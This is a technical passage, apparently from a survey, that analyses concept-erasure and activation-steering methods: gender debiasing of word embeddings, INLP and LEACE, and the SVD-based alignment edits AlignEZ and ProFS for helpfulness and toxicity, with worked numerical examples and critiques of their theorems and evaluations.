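Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, applied the method to language models. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time, from scratch on three collections of text. During training, they repeatedly halved the difference vector of each gendered pair, stacked the results as rows of a matrix, and applied SVD. They kept enough right singular vectors to capture 50% of the variation. A term in the training objective penalized the components of neutral words' embeddings along these directions.

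Uppaal and colleagues cite this matrix as the precedent for ProFS. It contains no midpoints, and halving the rows changes neither the directions nor the energy shares. Bordia and Bowman's word lists contain an accidental flipped label, with "wife" among the male words and "husband" among the female ones, but this does not affect them either.

Bordia and Bowman scored each word's bias by comparing how often it occurred near female and male words, both in the training text and in text that the model generated. They then computed the slope of the generated scores against the training scores, where a lower slope means that the model reproduces less of the bias. For the Wikipedia collection, the slope was 0.29 without the penalty and 0.20 with a weak one, with almost no loss in prediction quality. With a penalty fifty times stronger, the slope was 0.31, which they tentatively attribute to instability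 in the model. They also think it highly likely that the model retains bias that their measure doesn't detect, because the penalty applied only to the input word vectors and the rest of the network could still learn gender.

### What changes in the move to alignment

The algebra carries over to preference pairs unchanged, but the data do not resemble gendered word pairs very closely.

| | Debiasing word embeddings | Finding an alignment subspace |
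|---|---|---|
| Texts in a pair | Single words, such as "she" and "he" | Whole answers or sentences |
| Vector | One fixed vector per word | One vector per layer and token position, which depends on the preceding text |
| Difference within a pair | Mainly gender | Preference, but also length, format and content |
| Attribute | Fairly definite | Loose, such as helpfulness or toxicity |
| Source of the pairs | Researchers choose ten and check them against human judgement | A dataset, or the model itself, supplies many pairs |
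| Exemptions from the edit | A list of words that keep their gender | No comparable list |

The finding that one direction explains most of the variance therefore applies to ten carefully chosen pairs of words. It gives little reason to expect the same of answers, where the confounds alone could produce several large components. Even if one component dominated, researchers would still need to check what it represents. Bolukbasi and colleagues could do this by asking people whether "waitress" is female, but people disagree more about which of two answers is more helpful.

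A static embedding also allows an exact edit. After debiasing, the vector for "nurse" has no gender component wherever the word occurs, while "queen" keeps its own because it is on the list of exempt words. In a language model, the researcher has to repeat the SVD at each layer, and the edit applies to all text that passes through that layer. ProFS protects one direction, the average activation μ of the non-toxic texts, but it has no list of legitimate uses to exempt. The edit may therefore remove the same component from the activations whether a novel quotes an insult or a user writes one.

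### Gender information outside the gender direction

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) raised the main objection to the original method. They argue that removing the gender direction mostly hides the bias, because gender associations also appear in the distances between supposedly neutral words. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

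They tested this on the embedding of Bolukbasi and colleagues after neutralising and equalising, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They took the 500 most female-biased and the 500 most male-biased words, measured by projection onto the she–he direction in the original embedding. A standard algorithm sorted their debiased vectors into two clusters without the gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

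Gonen and Goldberg also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. After debiasing, it predicted the words' original bias with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before debiasing and 50% for random guessing. For professions, the correlation between a word's original bias and its number of male-biased neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61. They found similar results for a second method, which trains an embedding to concentrate gender information in one entry that users can then drop.

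These results are less surprising given how small the edit is. Bolukbasi and colleagues report an average absolute cosine of 0.08 between 327 occupation words and the gender direction. Neutralising a word with that cosine removes 0.08², or 0.64%, of its squared length, so its distances to other neutral words hardly change. The edit is larger for the most biased words, but it still removes only one of 300 dimensions.

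An example with two-entry vectors shows how gender information can remain after the gender direction is removed. Suppose that "she" and "he" differ only in the first entry, so the gender direction is (1, 0). Two female-biased words, "nurse" and "receptionist", have the vectors (1, 2) and (1, 3), and two male-biased words, "captain" and "architect", have (−1, −2) and (−1, −3). Removing the gender direction leaves second entries of 2 and 3 for the female-biased words and −2 and −3 for the male-biased ones, so any threshold near zero still separates the two groups perfectly.

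The experiments show that a word vector can have zero projection onto the gender direction and still contain gender information. They do not establish that all of this information is harmful. Some of the remaining similarity is legitimate, since "nurse" and "caregiver" would be neighbours even without stereotypes. Gonen and Goldberg also labelled words by their original she–he projection and tested those with the largest values, where recovery is presumably easiest.

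The same inference would be unsafe for a toxic subspace. After an edit like ProFS, other directions may still carry information about whether a text is toxic, which later layers could use. This matters if researchers want to claim that the model no longer represents toxicity. It matters less if they only want to change what the model writes, because they can measure that directly. It also matters less for steering that adds a helpful direction, because this does not depend on removing information.

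### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, responded with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions to remove from labelled examples instead of taking them from word pairs. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the word vectors, then projects the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that the classifier's weights map to zero. The classifier can then no longer predict gender, but a new one might still do so using a different direction, so INLP trains another on the projected vectors and repeats the process. For an attribute with two values, each round removes one direction, perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

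Ravfogel and colleagues aim for linear guarding, which they define as no linear classifier predicting the attribute better than always guessing its most common value. They used 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words from another embedding, GloVe. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two genders apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. The words no longer clustered by gender, and the kind of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used also did no better than chance.

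Ravfogel and colleagues also compared INLP with removing ten directions defined by the difference vectors of the ten original gendered pairs. A linear classifier achieved 54.4% accuracy after ten rounds of INLP and 80.7% after the ten directions were removed. The right singular vectors of the matrix of difference vectors span the same space as those vectors. So in this experiment, removing all the singular vectors, with an energy share of 100%, would still have left most of the words classifiable. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because INLP learned from thousands of labelled words and the alternative used twenty. But it shows that energy share measures how well a subspace fits the chosen pairs, which may cover only part of the attribute.

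After INLP, a small neural network still recovered gender from the projected vectors with 85.0% accuracy, and the correlation between a word's original bias and its neighbours' bias fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Ravfogel and colleagues also point out that a dataset of biographies can be guarded as a whole while a classifier still detects gender among the nurses alone. The guarantee also assumes that new data resemble the training data.

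Removing many directions can also damage other information. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from biographies encoded by BERT, an early transformer, and accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. *Null It Out* presents the large number of directions as evidence that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of dimensions. But *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the class averages, prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as INLP's 35 rounds did, and changed other words' neighbours less. The number of rounds may therefore reflect how INLP chooses its directions more than how many dimensions gender occupies.

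### LEACE and the difference between class means

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can suffice. It calls a dataset linearly guarded if no linear predictor of the class achieves a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss function. (A loss function scores prediction errors, and it is convex if the loss at an average prediction never exceeds the average of the losses.) Its main theorem states that a dataset is linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean vector. A linear predictor's average prediction within a class equals its prediction at the class mean. If the class means are equal, this average is the same for every class, and replacing every prediction with it cannot increase the expected loss.

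LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the class means equal with the smallest average squared change to the vectors. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the subspace that correlates with the class labels, and then reverses the rescaling. For two classes, that subspace has one dimension. In the example with "nurse" and "captain", the class means are (1, 2.5) and (−1, −2.5), so the relevant direction is (1, 2.5), not the pair direction (1, 0).

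| Word | Original | Remove the pair direction | Remove the direction between class means | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (0.17, −0.07) | (0, −0.5) |
| receptionist | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (−0.17, 0.07) | (0, 0.5) |
| captain | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) | (−0.17, 0.07) | (0, 0.5) |
| architect | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | (0.17, −0.07) | (0, −0.5) |

Both edits in the last two columns make the class means equal, and here "nurse" becomes identical to "architect". LEACE moves the words by an average squared distance of 7.25, slightly less than the 7.47 for the ordinary projection. LEACE can also remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. To erase 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still did not fully erase them.

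Classes with equal means can sometimes still be told apart. Suppose one class has the values −2 and 2 and the other has −1 and 1. Both means are zero, so the data are linearly guarded in the sense of the theorem. But a classifier that assigns values above 1.5 to the first class gets three of the four right, and one that uses the absolute value gets all four right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that linear scores can still be informative in ranking members of the two groups after their means have become equal.

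A guarantee for the whole dataset also does not extend to its parts. *LEACE* applied the method to the biographies, which reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited vectors brought the gap back up to 0.158. A plausible reason is that the guarantee does not cover gender differences within individual professions.

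Nonlinear detection is harder to prevent. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifiers of INLP with neural networks and uses their gradients to choose the projections, but *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can defeat every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information. This limitation matters in language models because the layers after an edit are nonlinear. Those layers may also rebuild the concept from other information, so *LEACE* also tests erasing it at every layer. LLaMA 7B seems to rely on part-of-speech information, since removing it this way raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69.

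Each preference pair contributes one text to each class, so the difference between the class means is the mean difference *m*. An edit that projects out an alignment subspace therefore makes preferred and dispreferred activations linearly guarded only if the subspace contains *m*. SVD does not ensure that it does. Removing the first singular vector leaves about a quarter of the length of *m* in the tilted example, and all of it in the weak-contrast example. ProFS also removes only directions perpendicular to μ, so any part of *m* along μ remains however many singular vectors it uses.

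## AlignEZ: a subspace from answers the model writes itself

AlignEZ steers a model using preference pairs that the model writes itself, so it needs no human preference labels. It also needs no further training. Adila and colleagues reason that a model has already learned from its training text what people consider a good answer, so the method only has to find the contrast between good and bad answers inside the model and strengthen it.

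*Representation-Centric Approaches to Foundation Model Adaptation*, a doctoral thesis (Adila, 2026), describes AlignEZ's predecessor, RoboShot, which was built for classifiers such as CLIP. These models classify a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of class names, and can mistake a landbird over water for a waterbird. RoboShot prompts a language model to list spurious and real differences between the classes, then turns pairs of phrases from the reply, such as "water background" and "land background", into difference vectors. It subtracts the picture vector's projection onto the spurious directions and adds its projection onto the real ones, which doubles that component. Across nine image and text tasks, accuracy on the group of examples with the lowest accuracy improved by an average of 15.98%. The prompt that produces each direction also determines whether RoboShot removes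 or adds it, whereas AlignEZ gets all its directions from one matrix and has to sort them afterwards.

The first version of AlignEZ, described in *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024), still found the helpful and harmful directions separately. It applied SVD to the activations of the helpful answers alone and used the first right singular vector as the helpful direction. For the harmful direction, it trained a linear classifier with contrast-consistent search, an objective that uses contrasting texts without labels. The helpful direction was questionable because the first singular vector of raw activations can be little more than the average activation, as it is in GPT-2.

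They reported that this version closed 31.6% of the gap between base models and their aligned counterparts, averaged over 18 combinations of model and dataset. Their detailed table gives this figure if two combinations where the aligned model did worse than the base model count as 100%, and one where both methods did worse counts as 0%. The other 15 combinations average 24.5%. The 2025 revision, *Alignment, Simplified*, replaced both directions with an SVD of the difference matrix.

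### How the model writes the pairs

For each query, the model first completes two descriptions. One prompt tells it that it is a creative assistant, for example, and has it fill in the qualities its answer should have. The other tells it to pretend to be a dull and boring assistant. The adjectives depend on the task. For prompts that try to elicit harmful answers (red-teaming), they are "responsible and safety-first" and "malicious". The model then answers the query twice, once with each description in the prompt. Adila and colleagues later test the method on the same queries, but the procedure never uses the correct answers to them.

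Adila and colleagues clustered the descriptions written by Llama 3.1 8B. Many are sensible. For mathematics and coding, a typical helpful description was to explain the solution in steps, and a typical harmful one was to give the wrong answer. Others are odd, such as a helpful description for mathematics that was to convince the user of the assistant's ethics, and a harmful one for red-teaming that was to show a commitment to protecting animals. The models are base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, so their answers may also not match the descriptions.

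AlignEZ therefore drops pairs whose two activations are too similar. Adila and colleagues cite research that links such pairs to a higher likelihood of dispreferred responses, but they give no threshold. The filter probably has little effect on the SVD. If it measures similarity at the layer where the SVD is computed, a near-identical pair has a short difference vector, and a vector's weight in DᵀD grows with the square of its length. A difference vector one tenth the usual length gets one hundredth of the usual weight.

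A separate check used a reward model, a network trained on preference data to score answers. Adila and colleagues report that the answer labelled helpful received the higher score in more than 55% of pairs at every model size. The full table in their appendix has two exceptions among its 16 combinations of model and task. The share was 53.4% for mathematics with Mistral-Nemo and 46.4% for red-teaming with Llama 3.2 3B. The average is 60.9%, so in about four pairs out of ten the reward model's scores did not match the intended label. The average rewards in the 46.4% row are identical to three decimals to those for the 1B model, which suggests a copying error in one of the rows.

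SVD tolerates such flipped labels. Pairs whose answers hardly differ in quality would be a bigger problem, since they contribute only accidental differences. The two sets of answers often had similar average rewards, such as 0.42 and 0.40 for writing with the 1B model. The gap was wider for red-teaming with the 8B model, at 0.40 and 0.24.

Generating more pairs does not solve this. Adila found that as the number of samples grew, the reward gap shrank and the answers became more repetitive. This limits how far the accidental differences can cancel out. Adila instead concludes that a method that works with few pairs has an advantage over DPO, which needs many.

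### From the difference matrix to directions

At each layer, AlignEZ builds the difference matrix from the answers' MLP outputs and applies SVD.

The printed equations do not make clear which singular vectors to use. Adila and colleagues stack the activations as rows and then transpose the matrix, so each pair becomes a column. They factor it as UΣV and take the directions from Vᵀ. But with pairs as columns, the right singular vectors have *K* entries, one per pair, instead of *d*. Adila writes the factorisation as UΣVᵀ but describes the directions as the columns of Vᵀ, although the singular vectors are its rows. The first version of the paper was consistent. It arranged the activations as columns before transposing, so the pairs became rows, and took the first row of the right-hand factor, which has *d* entries. The later equations therefore probably contain a notation error.

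The revised procedure also doesn't specify how many directions to keep or a minimum share of energy to capture, and this omission has larger consequences. The first version kept one direction. When there are fewer pairs than activation dimensions, *D* has at most *K* nonzero singular values. If AlignEZ keeps all *K* vectors, they capture 100% of the energy, including every accidental difference in length and wording. The edit also doesn't use the singular values, so it treats the direction ranked 300th the same as the direction ranked first.

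A user could even keep all *d* directions, since common software returns that many by default. The extra ones have a singular value of zero and are arbitrary. Keeping all *d* would make the "alignment subspace" the whole activation space.

### Selecting directions and editing activations

AlignEZ next selects directions separately for each query. Let *q* be the activation of the query at the given layer and *v* a singular vector. Adila gives these rules:

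to strengthen helpful content, keep v if cos(q, v) ≤ 0

to reduce harmful content, keep v if cos(q, v) > 0

The second rule targets components already active in the query. Adila and colleagues explain that the first rule leaves out directions the query's activation already represents well, so that the edit adds only what is missing and no single direction dominates. They call this filtering optional and describe it as a heuristic that improved results on certain tasks.

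While the model generates its answer, AlignEZ changes the MLP output *x* once for each direction kept:

to strengthen: x → x + tanh(x·v) v

to reduce: x → x − max(0, x·v) v

Tanh is close to its input near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. ReLU, max(0, x·v), is zero when x·v is negative. The directions are at right angles, so an edit along one doesn't change the components along the others, and the order of the edits doesn't matter.

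The two edits differ greatly in strength. ReLU removes a positive component, whatever its size. The tanh edit changes each component by at most 1, so it nearly doubles a component of 0.1 but raises a component of 10 only to 11. Even with 300 directions, the tanh edit can move the activation by at most √300, or about 17. Adila chose a bounded function because large changes in one layer can accumulate in later layers and spoil the text.

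The tanh edit also preserves the sign of the component. It takes 1 to 1.76 and −1 to −1.76, and leaves 0 at 0, so it cannot add a component that is absent. Adila and colleagues compare AlignEZ to an equaliser that turns up the channels where the alignment signal is strongest. The comparison fits, but turning up a channel amplifies whatever is on it. Likewise, if the activation lies on the dispreferred side of a direction, the edit pushes it further that way.

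Combined with the first selection rule, this can defeat the purpose of the edit. Suppose that *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the difference direction from the earlier numerical example, whose positive end is the preferred one. The query's last token has the activation (1, −2), and its component along *v* is 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −1. The cosine is negative, so the rule for helpful content keeps *v*. Since tanh(−1) is −0.76, the activation becomes

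(1, −2) − 0.76 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.54, −2.61)

Its component along *v* is now −1.76, further from the preferred end than before. The edit also applies to later tokens, whose components may differ in sign from the query's. But at the query's last token, where the model predicts the first word of its answer, the tanh edit cannot move a kept component towards the positive end unless edits in earlier layers have changed its sign.

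SVD could equally have returned (−0.6, −0.8). The component along that vector is 1, so the same direction would fall in the harmful group, and ReLU would remove it.

| Vector returned by SVD | Query's component along it | Group | Activation after the edit | Component along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | −1 | Helpful | (0.54, −2.61) | −1.76 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 1 | Harmful | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |

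Without the selection step, the arbitrary sign of *v* would not affect the tanh edit, because replacing *v* with −*v* also flips the sign of tanh(x·v) and leaves their product unchanged. The ReLU edit depends on the sign with or without the selection step.

### Choosing the layers

AlignEZ edits five layers in all the main experiments. It scores each layer by projecting the query's activation onto that layer's alignment subspace and measuring the length of the result:

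score = √((q·v₁)² + (q·v₂)² + …)

The five layers with the highest scores receive the edit. The first version instead chose the layers where the contrast-consistent classifier had the lowest loss, meaning that it best separated helpful from harmful answers. The new score does not measure separation. A layer can score highly because its MLP outputs are long vectors, or because the query's subject matter overlaps with accidental differences between the answers. If all *d* directions are kept, the score is the length of *q*.

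The score also tends to be higher for layers with long activations, which the tanh edit changes proportionally less because it moves them by at most 1 along each direction. Adila acknowledges that neither the score nor the choice of the top layers has a formal justification.

In later work in the same thesis, Adila trained small adapters to steer models at different points in each layer. Steering the residual stream after the whole layer outperformed steering the MLP output in seven of eight settings. This is a reason to test AlignEZ at that point, though the result may not carry over to directions from SVD, because the adapters learned their edits from data.

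### What the published procedure leaves open

The implementation may contain rules that the equations omit. In a February 2025 blog post, Adila and colleagues said the code was coming soon, but no public AlignEZ repository has been found. Chapter 4 of the thesis, which presents the method again a year later, gives no cut-off for the number of directions or rule for their signs.

Taken literally, the whole published procedure ignores which answer was meant to be helpful, not only the step that sorts the directions. The edits and the layer scores also depend only on the singular vectors and the activations to be edited, so reversing every label could leave the edit exactly the same.

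The method may still work. Base models may already lean towards the preferred end of many directions, in which case amplification would help. AlignEZ's code may also orient the vectors, for example by comparing them with the mean difference. But if the code follows the printed formulas, any benefit must come from amplifying and damping the contrast, because the formulas don't identify the preferred end.

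One experiment shows that the content of the pairs matters. Performance fell as Adila replaced more of the descriptions in the prompts with random words. The test covered only one model and one task, Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics and coding, where AlignEZ performs best. Swapping the helpful and harmful answers would be a sharper test because it would show whether the method uses the direction of the preference or only the subspace in which answers differ.

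### The two theorems

Adila and colleagues support the edit with two theorems about a simplified version of it. They write the activation at the last layer as a sum of concept vectors at right angles, each with a coefficient:

h = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + …

Of these concepts, *S* are harmful, *R* are helpful and *B* are benign. The simplified edit, which has no tanh or ReLU, subtracts the full projection onto each harmful direction or adds the full projection onto each helpful one.

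The main assumption is about the directions. Each one belongs to a single harmful or helpful concept, for which it has a fixed coefficient γ. Its coefficients for all other concepts are random noise around zero, with variance σ_a² for harmful and helpful concepts and σ_b² for benign ones. The total noise in a direction is then

N = (S + R − 1)σ_a² + Bσ_b²

If γ is the same for every direction, the first theorem bounds what is left of a harmful coefficient α on average after the removal:

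|average new α| ≤ |α| × [N / (γ² + N) + (S − 1)σ_a² / γ²]

The first term is what the matching direction fails to remove, and the second covers interference from the other harmful directions. The second theorem concerns a helpful coefficient after the addition:

average new α ≥ α × [1 + γ² / (γ² + N)]

With no noise, the harmful coefficient falls to zero and the helpful one doubles. (The main text of the second theorem prints S + B − 1 where the proof by Adila and colleagues has S + R − 1, and the thesis repeats the slip.)

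Noise from benign concepts adds up because there are so many of them. In an example with five harmful, five helpful and 1,000 benign concepts, γ = 1 and σ_a = 0.1, setting σ_b to 0.1 makes *N* about 10, and the bound is that at most 95% of the harmful coefficient remains. Lowering σ_b to 0.01 reduces *N* to 0.19 and the bound to 20%.

The fraction γ² / (γ² + N) is approximately the squared cosine of the angle between the direction and its concept. The theorems therefore amount to the fact that projecting out a direction removes a concept to the extent that the two coincide. This is correct, but it relies on an assumed match between directions and concepts, which the proofs do not derive from the difference matrix or the properties of SVD.

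There are good reasons to doubt the match. In the weak-contrast example, the first singular vector had no refusal component, and SVD may mix contrasts with equal energy. If there are only a few dozen harmful and helpful concepts, a procedure that keeps hundreds of directions also cannot assign each one to a different concept. And the theorems assume that the directions are already correctly labeled as harmful or helpful, but the actual procedure sorts them by an arbitrary sign.

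The second theorem also needs α to be positive, because a negative helpful coefficient would become more negative, as in the numerical example. If *v* points towards the helpful concept and noise is small, a positive α means that *v* has a positive cosine with the query. The rule for strengthening helpful content discards such directions, so in that case the theorem covers the directions that the procedure doesn't use.

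Adila describes the simplified analysis as conservative, because ReLU prevents some harmful changes and tanh limits the size of the edit. This is reasonable for removal but wrong for addition, where the theorem gives a lower bound on the increase and tanh makes the increase smaller. A coefficient of 10 that would double to 20 in the simplified version reaches only about 11 in the real one.

The thesis also tests the theorems on synthetic data, using a toy model with 30 words and three-dimensional embeddings. Each prompt contains five benign words and one harmful word, and a jailbreak succeeds if the model outputs a harmful word. Jailbreaks became rarer as γ increased and more common as either kind of noise increased. However, Adila sampled the directions from the assumed distribution instead of computing them by SVD, so the experiment supports the algebra but doesn't test whether SVD directions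 follow that distribution.

### Performance against the base models

The main evaluation covers four tasks and four base models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each edited model's answers with the unedited model's, scoring both from 1 to 10 in random order. The net win is the percentage of answers judged better minus the percentage judged worse. Adila compared AlignEZ with two steering methods that learn from human-labelled pairs, inference-time intervention (ITI) and contrastive activation addition (CAA). The table shows the net wins next to the share of AlignEZ's pairs in which the reward model preferred the helpful answer.

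| Model | Task | Helpful answer scored higher | AlignEZ | ITI | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mathematics and coding | 69.9% | 2.6 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| | Commonsense | 59.9% | 3.3 | 2.6 | −3.9 |
| | Writing | 56.2% | 7.5 | 5.7 | −5.6 |
| | Red-teaming | 55.8% | −2.2 | −4.0 | −11.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics and coding | 70.5% | 19.9 | 0.0 | −9.1 |
| | Commonsense | 57.1% | 7.2 | 17.0 | 23.3 |
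| | Writing | 56.4% | 4.4 | −15.5 | 1.4 |
| | Red-teaming | 46.4% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics and coding | 62.0% | 9.7 | 2.3 | 43.0 |
| | Commonsense | 58.8% | 12.1 | 14.3 | −11.6 |
| | Writing | 63.0% | 8.7 | 5.7 | 31.0 |
| | Red-teaming | 71.8% | 9.2 | 8.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | Mathematics and coding | 53.4% | 11.3 | 7.0 | 44.2 |
| | Commonsense | 64.4% | 17.4 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
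| | Writing | 55.2% | 0.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| | Red-teaming | 73.6% | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | | 60.9% | 7.2 | 3.6 | 7.4 |

AlignEZ has a positive net win in 14 of the 16 cells (87.5%), compared with 75% for ITI and 56.3% for CAA. Adila emphasises this consistency, which is the method's clearest advantage. But CAA's average net win is level with AlignEZ's (the averages for ITI and CAA were calculated from the table). A few very large gains raise CAA's average, and its median is 1.2 points, against 7.35 for AlignEZ. CAA does better than AlignEZ on the two larger models, averaging about 15 points on each, compared with 9.9 and 7.4 for AlignEZ.

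AlignEZ also seems to change the answers less than CAA does. On average, 61% of its comparisons end in a win or a loss, compared with 79% of CAA's, and the rest are presumably ties. On red-teaming with Mistral-Nemo, GPT-4 judged 4% of AlignEZ's answers better, 3% worse and the other 93% neither.

Each cell probably has too few queries to interpret on its own. Many of the percentages are consistent with samples of fewer than 100 queries. For example, the 1B model's writing result, 43.9% wins and 36.4% losses, matches 29 and 24 out of 66. At this size, the standard error is roughly 10 points for a typical cell and 2.5 points for the average of all 16. The average gain of 7.2 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, though the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the models share queries. The quality of the pairs correlates only weakly with the gains (about 0.27 across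 the cells).

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SVD, because the methods also used different data. ITI and CAA computed their directions from a general collection of human preferences, while AlignEZ used the model's own answers to the test queries, with prompts adapted to each task. Running CAA on the self-generated pairs, or AlignEZ on the human ones, would have separated the effect of the data from that of the method.

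GPT-4 judged the replies without reference answers, so a reply that shows its steps or sounds careful could win without being correct. Adila and colleagues list four examples of improvement, and two of them replace one wrong answer with another. The first is a question about the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. The unedited model answered $250. The edited model wrote out the three products but miscalculated the first and answered $380. The second is a riddle about how many brothers David has, given that he has three sisters with one brother each. The correct answer is zero, but the unedited model answered three and the edited model replied that the number cannot be determined.

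### Prompting, DPO and other uses

Adila also tried putting the helpful description in the prompt instead of making the edit, using the two smallest models. This lowered the net win in seven of eight cases, by as much as 55 points for mathematics with the 3B model. The exception was red-teaming with the same model, where prompting gained 4.5 points and AlignEZ 3.3. This shows that the edit does something that the descriptions alone don't. It also suggests that the "helpful" answers in the pairs are often worse than what the model writes without a description. Even poor answers can be useful, because SVD needs only a contrast with the harmful answers, which are worse.

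AlignEZ can also be added to a trained model. Adila and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on 1% of a preference dataset and then applied AlignEZ. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model matched one trained with DPO on 25% of the data. This match is more impressive if DPO alone gains a lot between 1% and 25%. In the first version of AlignEZ, DPO models with the edit had a net win over those without it of 3.0 points at 1% of the data and 0.9 points at 25%.

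Adila and colleagues report gains on multi-step mathematics, even for a strong reasoning model. They call the experiment a proof of concept, and the thesis chapter leaves it out. They attribute the gains to the subspace strengthening step-by-step reasoning and suppressing direct answers. That would fit the book-price example, where the edited model showed more of its working but was no more accurate.

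The edit appears to do little harm to factual accuracy. Adila and colleagues measured this with FActScore, the share of a text's individual claims that a source such as Wikipedia supports. The score fell from 0.458 to 0.452 for a Mistral model and from 0.444 to 0.436 for Llama 3.1 8B. Since neither score rose, the "helpful" direction does not make the models more truthful.

A follow-up method, Chameleon, uses the same SVD step to adapt a model to groups of users. The model writes one answer based on a particular user's history and one neutral answer, and the directions come from the differences between them. On a film-tagging task with a Mistral model, Adila reports an accuracy of 0.396 for users whose history was available and 0.363 for new users. A fine-tuning baseline scored 0.307 and 0.227. The contrast between personalised and neutral answers may suit the method better than helpfulness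 does, since a film tag is either correct or not, so no judge has to decide which answer is preferable.

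## ProFS: removing a toxic subspace from the weights

ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) uses the difference matrix to edit a model's weights. It treats every direction it selects as toxic and removes it completely. Unlike AlignEZ, it does not require classifying singular vectors as helpful or harmful, or choosing how far to push along each. Uppaal and colleagues developed ProFS to reduce toxic language, such as insults and obscenities, and compare it mainly with DPO.

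### The procedure

The preference pairs come from a 2024 study of how DPO reduces toxicity. Each non-toxic text derives from a Wikipedia article, and its toxic counterpart comes from PPLM, a method that uses a classifier to push a model's output towards a chosen attribute. ProFS then repeats four steps at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last:

1. Run the model on the pairs, usually 500, and record one activation per text. Subtract the non-toxic activation from the toxic one and stack the differences as rows.
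2. Average the non-toxic activations to get μ, and remove from every row its projection onto μ.
3. Apply SVD, keep the first *k* right singular vectors, and form the projection matrix P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ.
4. Replace the MLP's output matrix *W* with (I − P)W, where *I* is the identity matrix.

AlignEZ uses the activation at the last token. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adopts the ProFS extraction in its own method and averages the MLP output over the whole text. Uppaal and colleagues keep two singular vectors for GPT-2 and ten for larger models.

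An MLP has two main weight matrices. The first detects patterns in the incoming activation and produces a list of coefficients m₁, m₂ and so on. The second, *W*, turns these coefficients into the MLP's output by adding up its own columns, which researchers call value vectors:

Wm = m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + …

After the edit, the MLP output is (I − P)Wm, the old output minus its projection onto the toxic subspace. Subtracting this projection at every token while the model runs would give the same output, but ProFS edits the weights once in advance.

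The edit changes every value vector, not just the ones that look toxic. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked the value vectors of two small models by similarity to a toxic direction and switched off the top 500. Toxicity fell by only 0.08 on GPT-2 medium and 0.04 on Qwen3-0.6B, on a scale from 0 to 1. A value vector with a negative coefficient contributes its opposite, so vectors that look harmless can still add up to a toxic output. Removing a direction from every value vector prevents this.

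ProFS also removes a component regardless of its sign, whereas AlignEZ's ReLU edit removes only positive components. If one end of a direction corresponds to swearing and the other to formal prose, the edited MLP can no longer push the model towards either. But the edit doesn't change attention or the earlier layers, which can still add toxic components to the residual stream.

### What subtraction and projection cancel

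The method rests on the four-part model of an activation. In symbols, the toxic text x⁺ and the non-toxic text x⁻ of a pair are

x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + B̃f̃ + u⁺

x⁻ = a⁻μ + B̃f̃ + u⁻

The numbers a⁺ and a⁻ measure how much of the frequent-word direction μ each text contains. The columns of *B* are the toxic directions, and *f* lists the amount of each. B̃ and f̃ do the same for context, and u⁺ and u⁻ are noise. Subtraction cancels the context part, which is the same in both texts:

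x⁺ − x⁻ = (a⁺ − a⁻)μ + Bf + (u⁺ − u⁻)

Projecting out μ then cancels the frequent-word part:

(I − P_μ)(x⁺ − x⁻) = (I − P_μ)Bf + (I − P_μ)(u⁺ − u⁻)

where P_μ = μμᵀ/|μ|². With no noise and enough variety among the pairs, the first *k* singular vectors span exactly the toxic directions, apart from any part of them that lies along μ. With noise, they do so approximately.

For an example, suppose activations have three entries, for frequent words, toxicity and subject.

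| | Toxic text | Non-toxic text | Difference | After projecting out μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (8, 3, 4) | (4, 0, 4) | (4, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (2, 3, −4) | (6, 0, −4) | (−4, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |

The average non-toxic activation is μ = (5, 0, 0), which lies along the frequent-word axis. SVD of the raw differences ranks this axis first, with 64% of the energy. Projecting μ out of the differences leaves only the toxicity axis, so with *k* = 1 the edit turns an MLP output of (5, 3, 4) into (5, 0, 4). Without the projection, the same edit would produce (0, 3, 4), which is just as toxic as before and has lost its frequent-word part.

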